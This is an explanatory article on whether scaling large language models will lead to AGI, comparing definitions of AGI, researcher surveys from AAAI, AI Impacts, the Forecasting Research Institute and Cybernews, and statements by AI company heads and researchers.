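# Will scaling language models lead to artificial general intelligence? Expert opinion and the evidence

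## What the question means: language models, scaling and general intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and giving them more text and computing power, a strategy called scaling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at or above human level across most intellectual work. AI researchers disagree on whether scaling language models will lead to AGI or the models will level off short of it. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since "scaling", "AGI" and "lead to" each have more than one meaning in the debate.

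### How a language model is made and used

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight or parameter, which is learned in training rather than written by hand. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes how the layers come to detect features that no programmer specified. In an image model, for example, the first layers detect edges and later layers detect faces. Most leading models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model identify which parts of the input matter most for the meaning of the rest.

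Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each next one. After "I like to eat", a good model gives "bread" a high probability and "rocks" a low one. Developers use an algorithm to compare each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it, so the model can train on huge amounts. To predict well across textbooks, court rulings and computer code, a model has to learn something about what those texts describe. The two camps disagree, among other things, about how much it learns.

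After pre-training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes this by scoring many of the model's attempts and making attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the version that made chatbots usable, the scores come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, the scores can come from simply checking whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. Developers can then train a model on a very large number of problems without a person judging each attempt.

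The last step happens when somebody asks a question. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, find an error and start again. This uses more inference compute, the computing power needed to produce an answer, but doesn't change the model's weights. On hard problems, a longer run often gives a better result.

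### What developers add when they scale

Compute, or computing power, is the amount of arithmetic the chips perform, though the word can also mean the chips themselves. Parameters are the weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. Kimi K3, the largest of the leading models with freely downloadable weights as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. In pre-training, data means the number of tokens the model processes. The arithmetic needed to process one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so the compute for a pre-training run grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. A developer with ten times the compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of both. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

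Scaling means raising these amounts while keeping the same kind of method. The transformer was a new method, while GPT-3, in 2020, was mostly a much larger GPT-2. Reasoning models are harder to classify, because teaching a model to work through long chains of steps was a new technique, but running the same recipe on more problems, with longer chains, is scaling. The distinction matters more now because, as Bengio and colleagues write, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. People who said that bigger pre-training runs would not be enough can cite that shift in their favour. So can people who said that more compute would keep improving models, since much of the new compute goes into this later training and use.

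### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic standard, and a system could meet it while being unable to do many jobs.

Surveys of researchers tend to set a higher threshold. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a separate group of respondents about full automation of labour, when the same is true of every occupation. They told both groups to exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two definitions are nearly identical, but respondents put the milestones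 about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence from psychometrics, and split cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI. They acknowledge that equal weighting is a choice, and a different weighting would give different totals.

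| Definition | Whom the machine must beat or match | Over what range | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans; the machine must also be highly autonomous | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Every task | Included by the wording, though some respondents may have read it otherwise |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Every occupation | Included; truck driver and surgeon are among the examples |
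| Broad cognition (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Excluded |

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and fall short under another. When Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. Its total was 57%, against 27% for GPT-4 from 2023. A successor with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, but they would still consider it an amnesiac and not AGI. If an employer could make up for the gap by giving the system a written file at the start of every job, and it then outperformed people, on its own, at most paid work, OpenAI's charter would class it as AGI. It would still not qualify as HLMI if people remained better at even one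 task, such as learning a client's habits over ten years. Conversely, a system that scored 100% on the cognitive test but could not drive a truck or operate on a patient would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, yet far short of the full automation of labour.

Different definitions of AGI also lead to different conclusions about real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing models are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tests this claim against several types of definition. The claim holds if AGI is defined by task performance, but not if it is defined by psychometric profile or by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions can't settle the matter without data on machines replacing labour. Aguilera Briones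 chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact verdicts reflect one person's judgement. The paper's explanation for the verdicts is more persuasive than its scoring. The definitions measure different quantities, so more test results alone will not resolve the disagreement.

Some critics would drop the term. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports the view that the term is little more than marketing. Even OpenAI gives AGI less prominence in its 2026 principles than in its charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The criticism is fair when someone claims that AGI is near without defining it, but it has much less force when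 the claim includes a definition.

Definitions also change when later reports paraphrase them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) paraphrase OpenAI's standard as performance "at or above human level". This omits autonomy and includes systems that only match humans, whereas OpenAI's standard requires systems to "outperform" them. They also define HLMI using the wording of an older survey, which asked only about most professions and a typical human, and describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, although the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption. They disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the report, with people directing, checking and revising. The report frames the debate usefully, but its facts need to be checked against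 their sources.

Part of that framing distinguishes between a capability's first appearance, its spread into products, and any measurable effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. The question about scaling concerns the capability. Sarma and colleagues also point out that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement, because people who share a definition, an employer and data still reach very different conclusions.

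### Will the gains continue, and would they be enough?

Once the definition is fixed, two questions remain. The continuation question is whether scaling will keep improving capabilities. The sufficiency question is whether the resulting capabilities would amount to AGI. Sarma and colleagues draw this distinction but describe only two of the four equally coherent positions. One camp expects continued gains and thinks them sufficient, and the other expects a plateau and thinks current approaches insufficient.

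| | What scaling delivers amounts to AGI | What scaling delivers falls short of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains continue** | Models improve until they meet the definition | Models improve year after year, and some required ability never appears |
| **Gains level off** | Progress flattens, but only after the models have met the definition | Progress flattens too early |

The lower left cell is possible under a modest definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that outperforms people at most paid work, progress could fade soon after that point and AGI would already exist. If the bar is HLMI, the same system with the same fading progress belongs in the lower right. A forecaster can therefore move from one column to the other without changing any belief about what models will be able to do. The choice of row does not depend on the definition of AGI, because a claim about continued gains requires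 only a measure of capability.

Many sceptics probably belong in the upper right cell. The RAND report notes that both sides expect benchmark scores, the results on standard tests, to keep rising, which is hard to reconcile with its label of "plateau and insufficiency". Someone who thinks language models lack a lasting memory, or a grasp of cause and effect, can accept that scores will keep rising without changing their view. Rising scores are evidence against a plateau, but they are evidence against insufficiency only if the tests measure the ability in dispute. Sarma and colleagues would therefore watch how the next, much larger models handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, causal inference and long tasks with many steps. They concede that nobody yet has a test that cleanly separates real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples.

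A plateau here means a lasting fall in gains while the inputs keep growing. If progress slowed because money or electricity ran short, the method would remain untried at larger scale. A reported slowdown is therefore weak evidence of a plateau unless the inputs are known to have kept growing.

### Three senses of "stepping stone"

People on both sides call language models a stepping stone to AGI, and they can mean quite different things by it.

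In the strongest sense, language models themselves become AGI. The system that eventually qualifies is a larger, better-trained descendant of today's models, with other improvements but no new paradigm. This is the view that depends on a yes to the sufficiency question.

A language model might also become one component of a larger system, supplying language and general knowledge while planning or memory works on other principles. For example, the system might join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, the older style of AI built on explicit rules. Scaling would then have produced something that AGI needs, but not AGI itself. A researcher who says that language models are "not enough" may mean this, and may expect the missing parts soon.

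In the remaining sense, the language model is a tool that people, or eventually machines, use to invent its successor, which might contain no language model at all. A model that fails the cognitive test could therefore still help build a system that passes it. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* says the company believes that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. OpenAI sells such systems, so this is a statement of strategy as much as a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case "Recursive AI," a system that carries out all of AI research and development without human input and produces markedly more advanced systems. They define it separately from AGI and allow that strategically important kinds of AI can come before AGI or after it.

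This third route weakens the usual sceptical conclusion, because work on language models could lead to AGI even if the models can never be AGI themselves. To rule it out, a sceptic also needs to claim that today's architectures could not invent the ones that would succeed, because doing so takes conceptual leaps they cannot reliably make. Sarma and colleagues record this claim as a variant of the insufficiency view. It is much stronger than the claim that language models can never be AGI, and it would still not be enough, since human researchers could make the leaps themselves and use the models only to write code and run experiments faster.

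### What counts as a current method

Forecasts about "current methods" depend on which methods count as current. According to the RAND report, supporters of scaling allow for incremental improvements to the architecture and for "scaffolding", meaning aids such as tools, document retrieval and written-out reasoning. Supporters could hardly be proved wrong if every later invention counted as incremental, nor could sceptics if every addition counted as a new paradigm. The term ordinarily covers transformer-based models with pre-training, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, though some cases are borderline.

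A model with tools is the easiest case. The model writes a request for a web search or a calculation, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model reads the result as text. Leading products already work this way, so if "current methods" excluded tools, the term would describe something hardly anybody uses. Whether the ability belongs to the model or to the calculator matters under a cognitive definition of general intelligence, but not under an economic one, which requires only that the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking workarounds for real breadth.

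Heavy reinforcement learning (RL) raises a different doubt. If developers spent more compute on RL than on pre-training, the model would still be the same kind of network, but most of its training would have rewarded correct proofs and working programs rather than good guesses about the next word. The familiar objection that a machine for predicting text can only ever predict text fits pre-training, but it would need a new argument against a model trained this way. RL is already widely used, so it counts as a current method. But a reliable way to reward good judgement over months of work, where success can't be checked quickly, would be a new invention rather than more scaling.

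Architecture does not clearly separate one paradigm from another either. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the transformer's full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The others use a recurrent design, which carries a running summary forward. But Kimi K3 has the same training stages and uses as its rivals, so it is hard to call it a different paradigm.

Added memory is hard to classify because the phrase covers several techniques. A system can keep notes in a file and read them back at the start of each session, or it can search a database of past conversations. Both are scaffolding. The model receives the old material as new text, and its weights do not change. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this kind of retrieval cannot replace the integrated memory needed to learn from experience, and they list continual learning among the unsolved problems on the way to AGI.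 A model that kept updating its own weights as it worked, and retained what it learned without losing what it already knew, would have an ability that the usual process of training, release and use does not provide. It would fall outside current methods on any definition strict enough to be useful. Notes in a file are a current method, and if they turn out to be good enough for most paid work, a system will meet the economic definition of AGI while still scoring zero on memory under the cognitive definition.

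## What surveys of researchers have found

The best-known survey result on scaling comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Respondents had to decide for themselves which approaches counted as current, and their answers depend on where they drew that line. In surveys about when human-level AI will arrive, respondents can assume any method, so a forecast of the 2040s may depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. This difference in the questions accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between surveys.

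### Whether current approaches would be enough

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chaired the panel of 24 experienced researchers behind the report and announced it at the society's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also surveyed the wider AAAI community. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students (AAAI, 2025). Most respondents (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

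Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) on embodied AI, meaning robots and other agents with bodies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports that 36% (about 170) answered on public perceptions of AI. If the AGI theme attracted a share in the same range, the 76% who doubted scaling were 76% of somewhere between 150 and 260 researchers. If 170 answered, for example, about 130 doubted scaling, which is 27% of the full sample, and the other 305 people gave no view. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* nevertheless applied the 76% to all 475 respondents.

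People tend to choose the themes they care about. In each of the three groups, between 72% and 79% called the theme relevant to their own research, and the chapters on embodiment and perception both include warnings about self-selection. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for AGI, because people who work towards it and people who are tired of hearing about it both have a reason to answer.

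Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models", and The Decoder made a similar change in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The substitution is fairly safe logically, because current approaches include language models, and anyone who doubts that scaling all of them would produce AGI should also doubt that scaling language models alone would. But it obscures the range of methods that respondents may have had in mind. OpenAI's first reasoning model was still new when they answered. Some may have pictured ever larger pre-training runs, and others everything a leading company does, including reinforcement learning and tools. Both groups could have chosen "unlikely", but only the second would have been judging current methods in the usual sense.

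RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* also describes a vast majority with this view. This is a much stronger claim than doubt about scaling, because it also excludes neural designs that nobody has invented yet. One would expect fewer people to accept it, but more did. Some respondents may have counted hybrids, such as a language model that calls a theorem prover, as a current approach but not as a neural network alone. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

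AAAI asked respondents who chose the reasoning theme what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% answered 50% or more. This shows that many of these respondents favour hybrid systems, but the answers do not estimate a measurable quantity, because 50% could refer to a system's code, its computation or its number of components. Support for symbolic methods was also weaker when AAAI asked what makes a process count as reasoning, with only 23.7% requiring a formal system and solver.

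A much newer poll asked about methods more directly. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, according to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Among them, 52.4% (54 people) said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% (20) said current methods are sufficient and 26.2% (27) said they might be.

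Opinion may well have shifted, but these two surveys cannot establish that doubt fell from 76% to 52% in about a year and a half. The different answer options could produce that drop by themselves. A researcher who sees a 30% chance that scaling will suffice would answer "unlikely" on AAAI's scale, but could reasonably choose Cybernews's option that current methods might be enough. Together, the 26.2% and the 52.4% make up 78.6% of the Cybernews sample who did not say that current methods suffice, which is close to AAAI's figure. The Cybernews sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be about ten percentage points either way.

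### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of surveys on when advanced AI will arrive. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that, for this survey, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The group received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 wave had 2,778 participants.

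The main questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Different respondents answered the questions about each. The table gives the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

| Wave | Answers analysed | Venues sampled | HLMI | Every occupation | Gap |
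|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For HLMI, Portfolio gives 2061 for the 2016 wave and 2059 for the 2022 wave, the latter a year earlier than in the table. It describes the change since 2016 as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year fall come from the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect either changed opinions or a changed sample. The largest revision came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI Impacts expanded its sample from two venues to six, so the two causes are hard to separate. The five-year revision between 2023 and 2024 is smaller but better evidence of a change in opinion, because both waves sampled the same six venues.

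The gap between the last two dates in each row should not exist. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, but the group asked about it gave a date 56 years later than the group asked about HLMI. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption, so the two groups' combined forecasts cannot both be right. No individual need have contradicted themselves, since each answered about only one milestone.

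According to Portfolio, the survey team still cannot explain the gap, though it thinks the definitions and the phrasing of the questions may contribute. One plausible explanation is that people who read "every task" think of problems a computer could be given, while people who read "every occupation" think of nurses, plumbers and judges. The choice of wording moves the date about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did. A headline that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 uses the earlier of the survey's two dates. The wording also affects the trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the date for HLMI became 5 years earlier and the date for every occupation became 18 years earlier.

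Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer requested. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how likely a milestone is by a given year, and asks the other half by what year it will reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues note that alternative framings of survey questions produce substantially different results, whereas people with stable forecasts in mind would give the same curve in both versions.

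For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range rather than a single median year. Pooling the answers on tasks and occupations, it gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the 2023 wave, the HLMI question alone gave a 50% chance by 2047, so full automation by the late 2040s looks less likely when both questions are counted. The range is harder to quote than a single year, but it better reflects how much the respondents disagreed.

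The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a standing panel instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

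The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. A person who gave exactly those two median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach even odds only some years later. AI Impacts' date of 2042 for HLMI does not depend on that assumption, so the two forecasts are further apart than they look. HLMI, read literally, is also the harder standard because it covers physical work, yet it has the earlier date. Here again, the wording and the choice of respondents seem to matter more than the difficulty of the milestone.

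The panel's question was also about agreement among the panellists, and forecasting what they will say is different from forecasting what will happen. The institute had earlier asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average expert expected 23%. The first version of its report presented such answers as plain probabilities, but the institute restored the original wording after a critic writing as titotal objected, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*. The wording matters because if 23% of panellists were certain to choose the rapid scenario and the other 77% to choose something slower, the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero. Agreement that AGI has arrived is likely to be delayed, because experts may go on arguing for years after a system that some of them accept as AGI appears.

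In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The definition of AGI helps explain why these answers are so much earlier than those in other surveys. Playtech gives it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This requires much less than being able to do every task or every occupation.

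### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI soon

AAAI's 76% and AI Impacts' median date of 2042 are compatible, because the same researcher could doubt scaling and still expect AGI by about then. For example, she might see a 20% chance that scaling current approaches will produce AGI, and expect that to happen by 2042 if it happens at all. If scaling fails, she might give new ideas a 40% chance of producing AGI by the same year. Her total chance of AGI by 2042 would be 20% plus 40% of 80%, or 52%. She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to be enough and give AI Impacts a date close to its median. The surveys don't show how many researchers hold both views, because AAAI did not ask for a date in its scaling question and AI Impacts did not ask for a route in its HLMI question.

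The Cybernews poll asked both when AGI will arrive and whether it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If every participant answered both questions, 68 of the 103 said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 gave both answers. If none of the 19 thought AGI already existed, all of them expected the breakthrough within five years. Some may have answered inconsistently, though. At least three of the 23 who said AGI exists did not say that current methods suffice, even though any existing AGI must have been built with current methods. The results therefore support the idea that some researchers doubt scaling but still expect AGI soon, but they don't give a reliable count.

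Some respondents may expect a breakthrough soon because they think AI will help find it. In the same poll, 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to create a better version of itself with little human involvement, already exists. Another 21.4% expected it within two years. These researchers could believe that current methods will fall short of AGI but still produce a system that invents what is missing. Playtech does not break the answers down by person, so it is unclear whether the respondents who think a breakthrough is needed are the same ones who expect self-improvement.

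The surveys conflict on dates even after allowing for their different definitions of AGI. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast, most experts could agree by the early 2030s that AGI exists, but that would be considerably earlier than the forecast suggests. Two-thirds of the Cybernews sample put AGI within five years or in the past. The Cybernews survey's lower bar for AGI explains part of the difference. The rest implies either that the two samples contain very different kinds of researcher, or that it will take decades to get from doing a wide range of tasks well to beating top professionals in every desk job. The second possibility would be a version of the sceptics' position, since it means years of impressive systems that never quite cover the full range of work.

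### Who answered, and how old the answers are

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey answered it. If those who did not answer hold somewhat different views, the true median could be well away from 2042. The previous survey, in 2023, had the same problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited but did not take part. She told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. She also named AI ethics conferences that she considers top venues, none of which is among the six from which AI Impacts draws its names.

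Some evidence counts against her first suspicion. The AI Impacts team checked that wave for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one easily identified kind of researcher dominates the results. The check can't rule out the other problem, because people with strong views about AGI may be more willing to answer within every group, and publication records don't reveal non-respondents' views. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, and she accepts that the group's terse write-up of the 2022 wave may have contributed. Her case is strongest when AI Impacts is compared with other surveys, because it at least starts from a defined list of people and can report what share of them replied.

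The survey team thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the leading models, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names, Portfolio reports. AAAI's 19% in corporate research doesn't make up for this, since that category covers many companies that train no large models. Underrepresenting these researchers leaves out relevant knowledge, because they see unreleased systems months before outsiders do and know which scaling experiments failed. It also reduces a conflict of interest, because their employers benefit if people believe AGI is near. Many academics regard such claims from company leaders as marketing, according to Fortune (2025).

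This bias probably shifts estimates towards later dates. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. But those heads are not typical employees, and an ordinary engineer at the same company could hold a very different view. An anonymous survey of technical staff at these companies would be more useful here than a survey of another thousand academics.

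The answers also become outdated quickly. AI Impacts' respondents gave their dates 22 months before October 2026, and AAAI's respondents answered before OpenAI released GPT-5. In the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the HLMI date moved five years earlier. If that pace had continued, the same survey would now give a date in the mid-2030s. One interval is weak support for that projection, and the Forecasting Research Institute's later, stricter question produced a date of 2050. Still, the 2042 figure is best treated as what researchers thought at the end of 2024. Age matters even more for AAAI's result, because "current approaches" in an early 2025 survey cannot include methods introduced later.

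### How accurate the forecasters have been

No group of experts has a track record of predicting AGI, because on most definitions it has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most important weakness of expert surveys, since knowing a lot about AI systems does not guarantee skill at predicting when future ones will arrive. Weather forecasters learn whether it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance, but a researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 gets no such feedback, and a single arrival date would not be enough to judge her forecasting.

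Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked sooner. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared its panel's predictions with benchmark results. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

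This is the best evidence so far on how such forecasts go wrong, and it counts against reading 2050 as a neutral central estimate. It does not settle how far to move the date, because the error concerns test scores, while the AGI question concerns professional work in every desk-based occupation. If the tests miss abilities that the work requires, an expert could greatly underestimate progress on them and still be right about AGI. If the tests capture most of what matters, that expert's AGI date is probably too late as well. Anyone who corrects the panel's AGI date by the size of its benchmark error is therefore already assuming an answer to whether scaling is enough.

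A median can also make a panel look more certain than it is. Sarma and colleagues report that in the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%. Both groups had access to much the same public evidence. Most of the experts still agreed on a broader forecast, with the median panellist expecting AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Effects on that scale could come from AGI or from a very useful technology that falls short of it.

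## What leading researchers and company heads have said

Prominent researchers and company heads explain their views at length in interviews, so their claims are easier to interpret than survey answers, which don't show what a respondent meant by terms such as "current approaches". These researchers and executives are not a representative sample, and most have money or a reputation at stake. Some think scaling current methods is enough to reach AGI, some think it will also take a few new ideas, and others think language models are the wrong basis for it.

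| Speaker | Date | Claim | What AGI means to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | Existing methods may be enough | Nobel-level ability, plus the use of any software a person can use |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | February and June 2026 | AGI by about 2028; betting against scaling is misguided | Calls the term under-defined |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Spring 2026 | "70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer |
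| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | January and October 2026 | Probably needs one or two more breakthroughs; two to three years away | Every human cognitive ability, including the rarest creativity |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Scaling will keep helping, but something important is missing | Prefers to aim for a system that can learn any job |
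| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | February 2025 | Scaling up language models alone will not reach human-level AI | Human-level AI, without further detail |
| Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning pioneer | 2025 | Language models have serious limitations | None stated |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | March 2026 | Scaling has not led to AGI, and new architectures are needed | Thinks AGI may be the wrong goal for now |
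| François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize | 2024 | OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years | None stated |

### Scaling current methods is enough

Amodei makes the most detailed case for this view. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still held the version of the scaling hypothesis that he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, clever new techniques matter little, and progress depends on a short list of inputs. The main ones are raw compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning.

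Amodei is more cautious in his claim about AGI. Models gain broad knowledge in training, and they can also learn from the text they are given during a task. He thinks these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", but says he doesn't know for sure. He gives a 90% chance of reaching that point within ten years, and has a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it will take one to three. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

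Amodei's 90% includes futures in which somebody adds continual learning, the ability to go on learning after release, so it is not a measure of his confidence that current methods suffice. Anthropic is working on continual learning, and Amodei sees a good chance of a solution within a year or two. He thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year even without continual learning.

Altman is less specific about the route. In February, he told student programmers that a current sophomore would graduate "into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Sophomores would normally graduate in 2028. In later remarks at Stanford, reported in June in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". He cited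 an OpenAI model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve. He also conceded that on very long tasks requiring good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people".

Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI had arrived, and that it would clearly come within a couple of years. In remarks quoted by R&D World, he described AGI as an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though with uneven skill. He agrees with Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, that today's best models can solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at some very simple ones, but he considers this compatible with AGI as long as the weakest skills are good enough. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, used an even less demanding definition and said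 AGI already exists. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

### Scaling plus a few new ideas

Hassabis thinks current methods will take AI most of the way to AGI. In January, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, asked him whether language models had reached their limits. Hassabis said it wasn't yet clear whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed he would say that AGI needs one or two more big innovations. He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of the final system, and his only question was whether it would need other components too.

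He also thinks scaling still works. He told Kantrowitz that pre-training, later training and long reasoning all had plenty of room left. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he called the returns from scaling "still very substantial", though somewhat lower than at the start.

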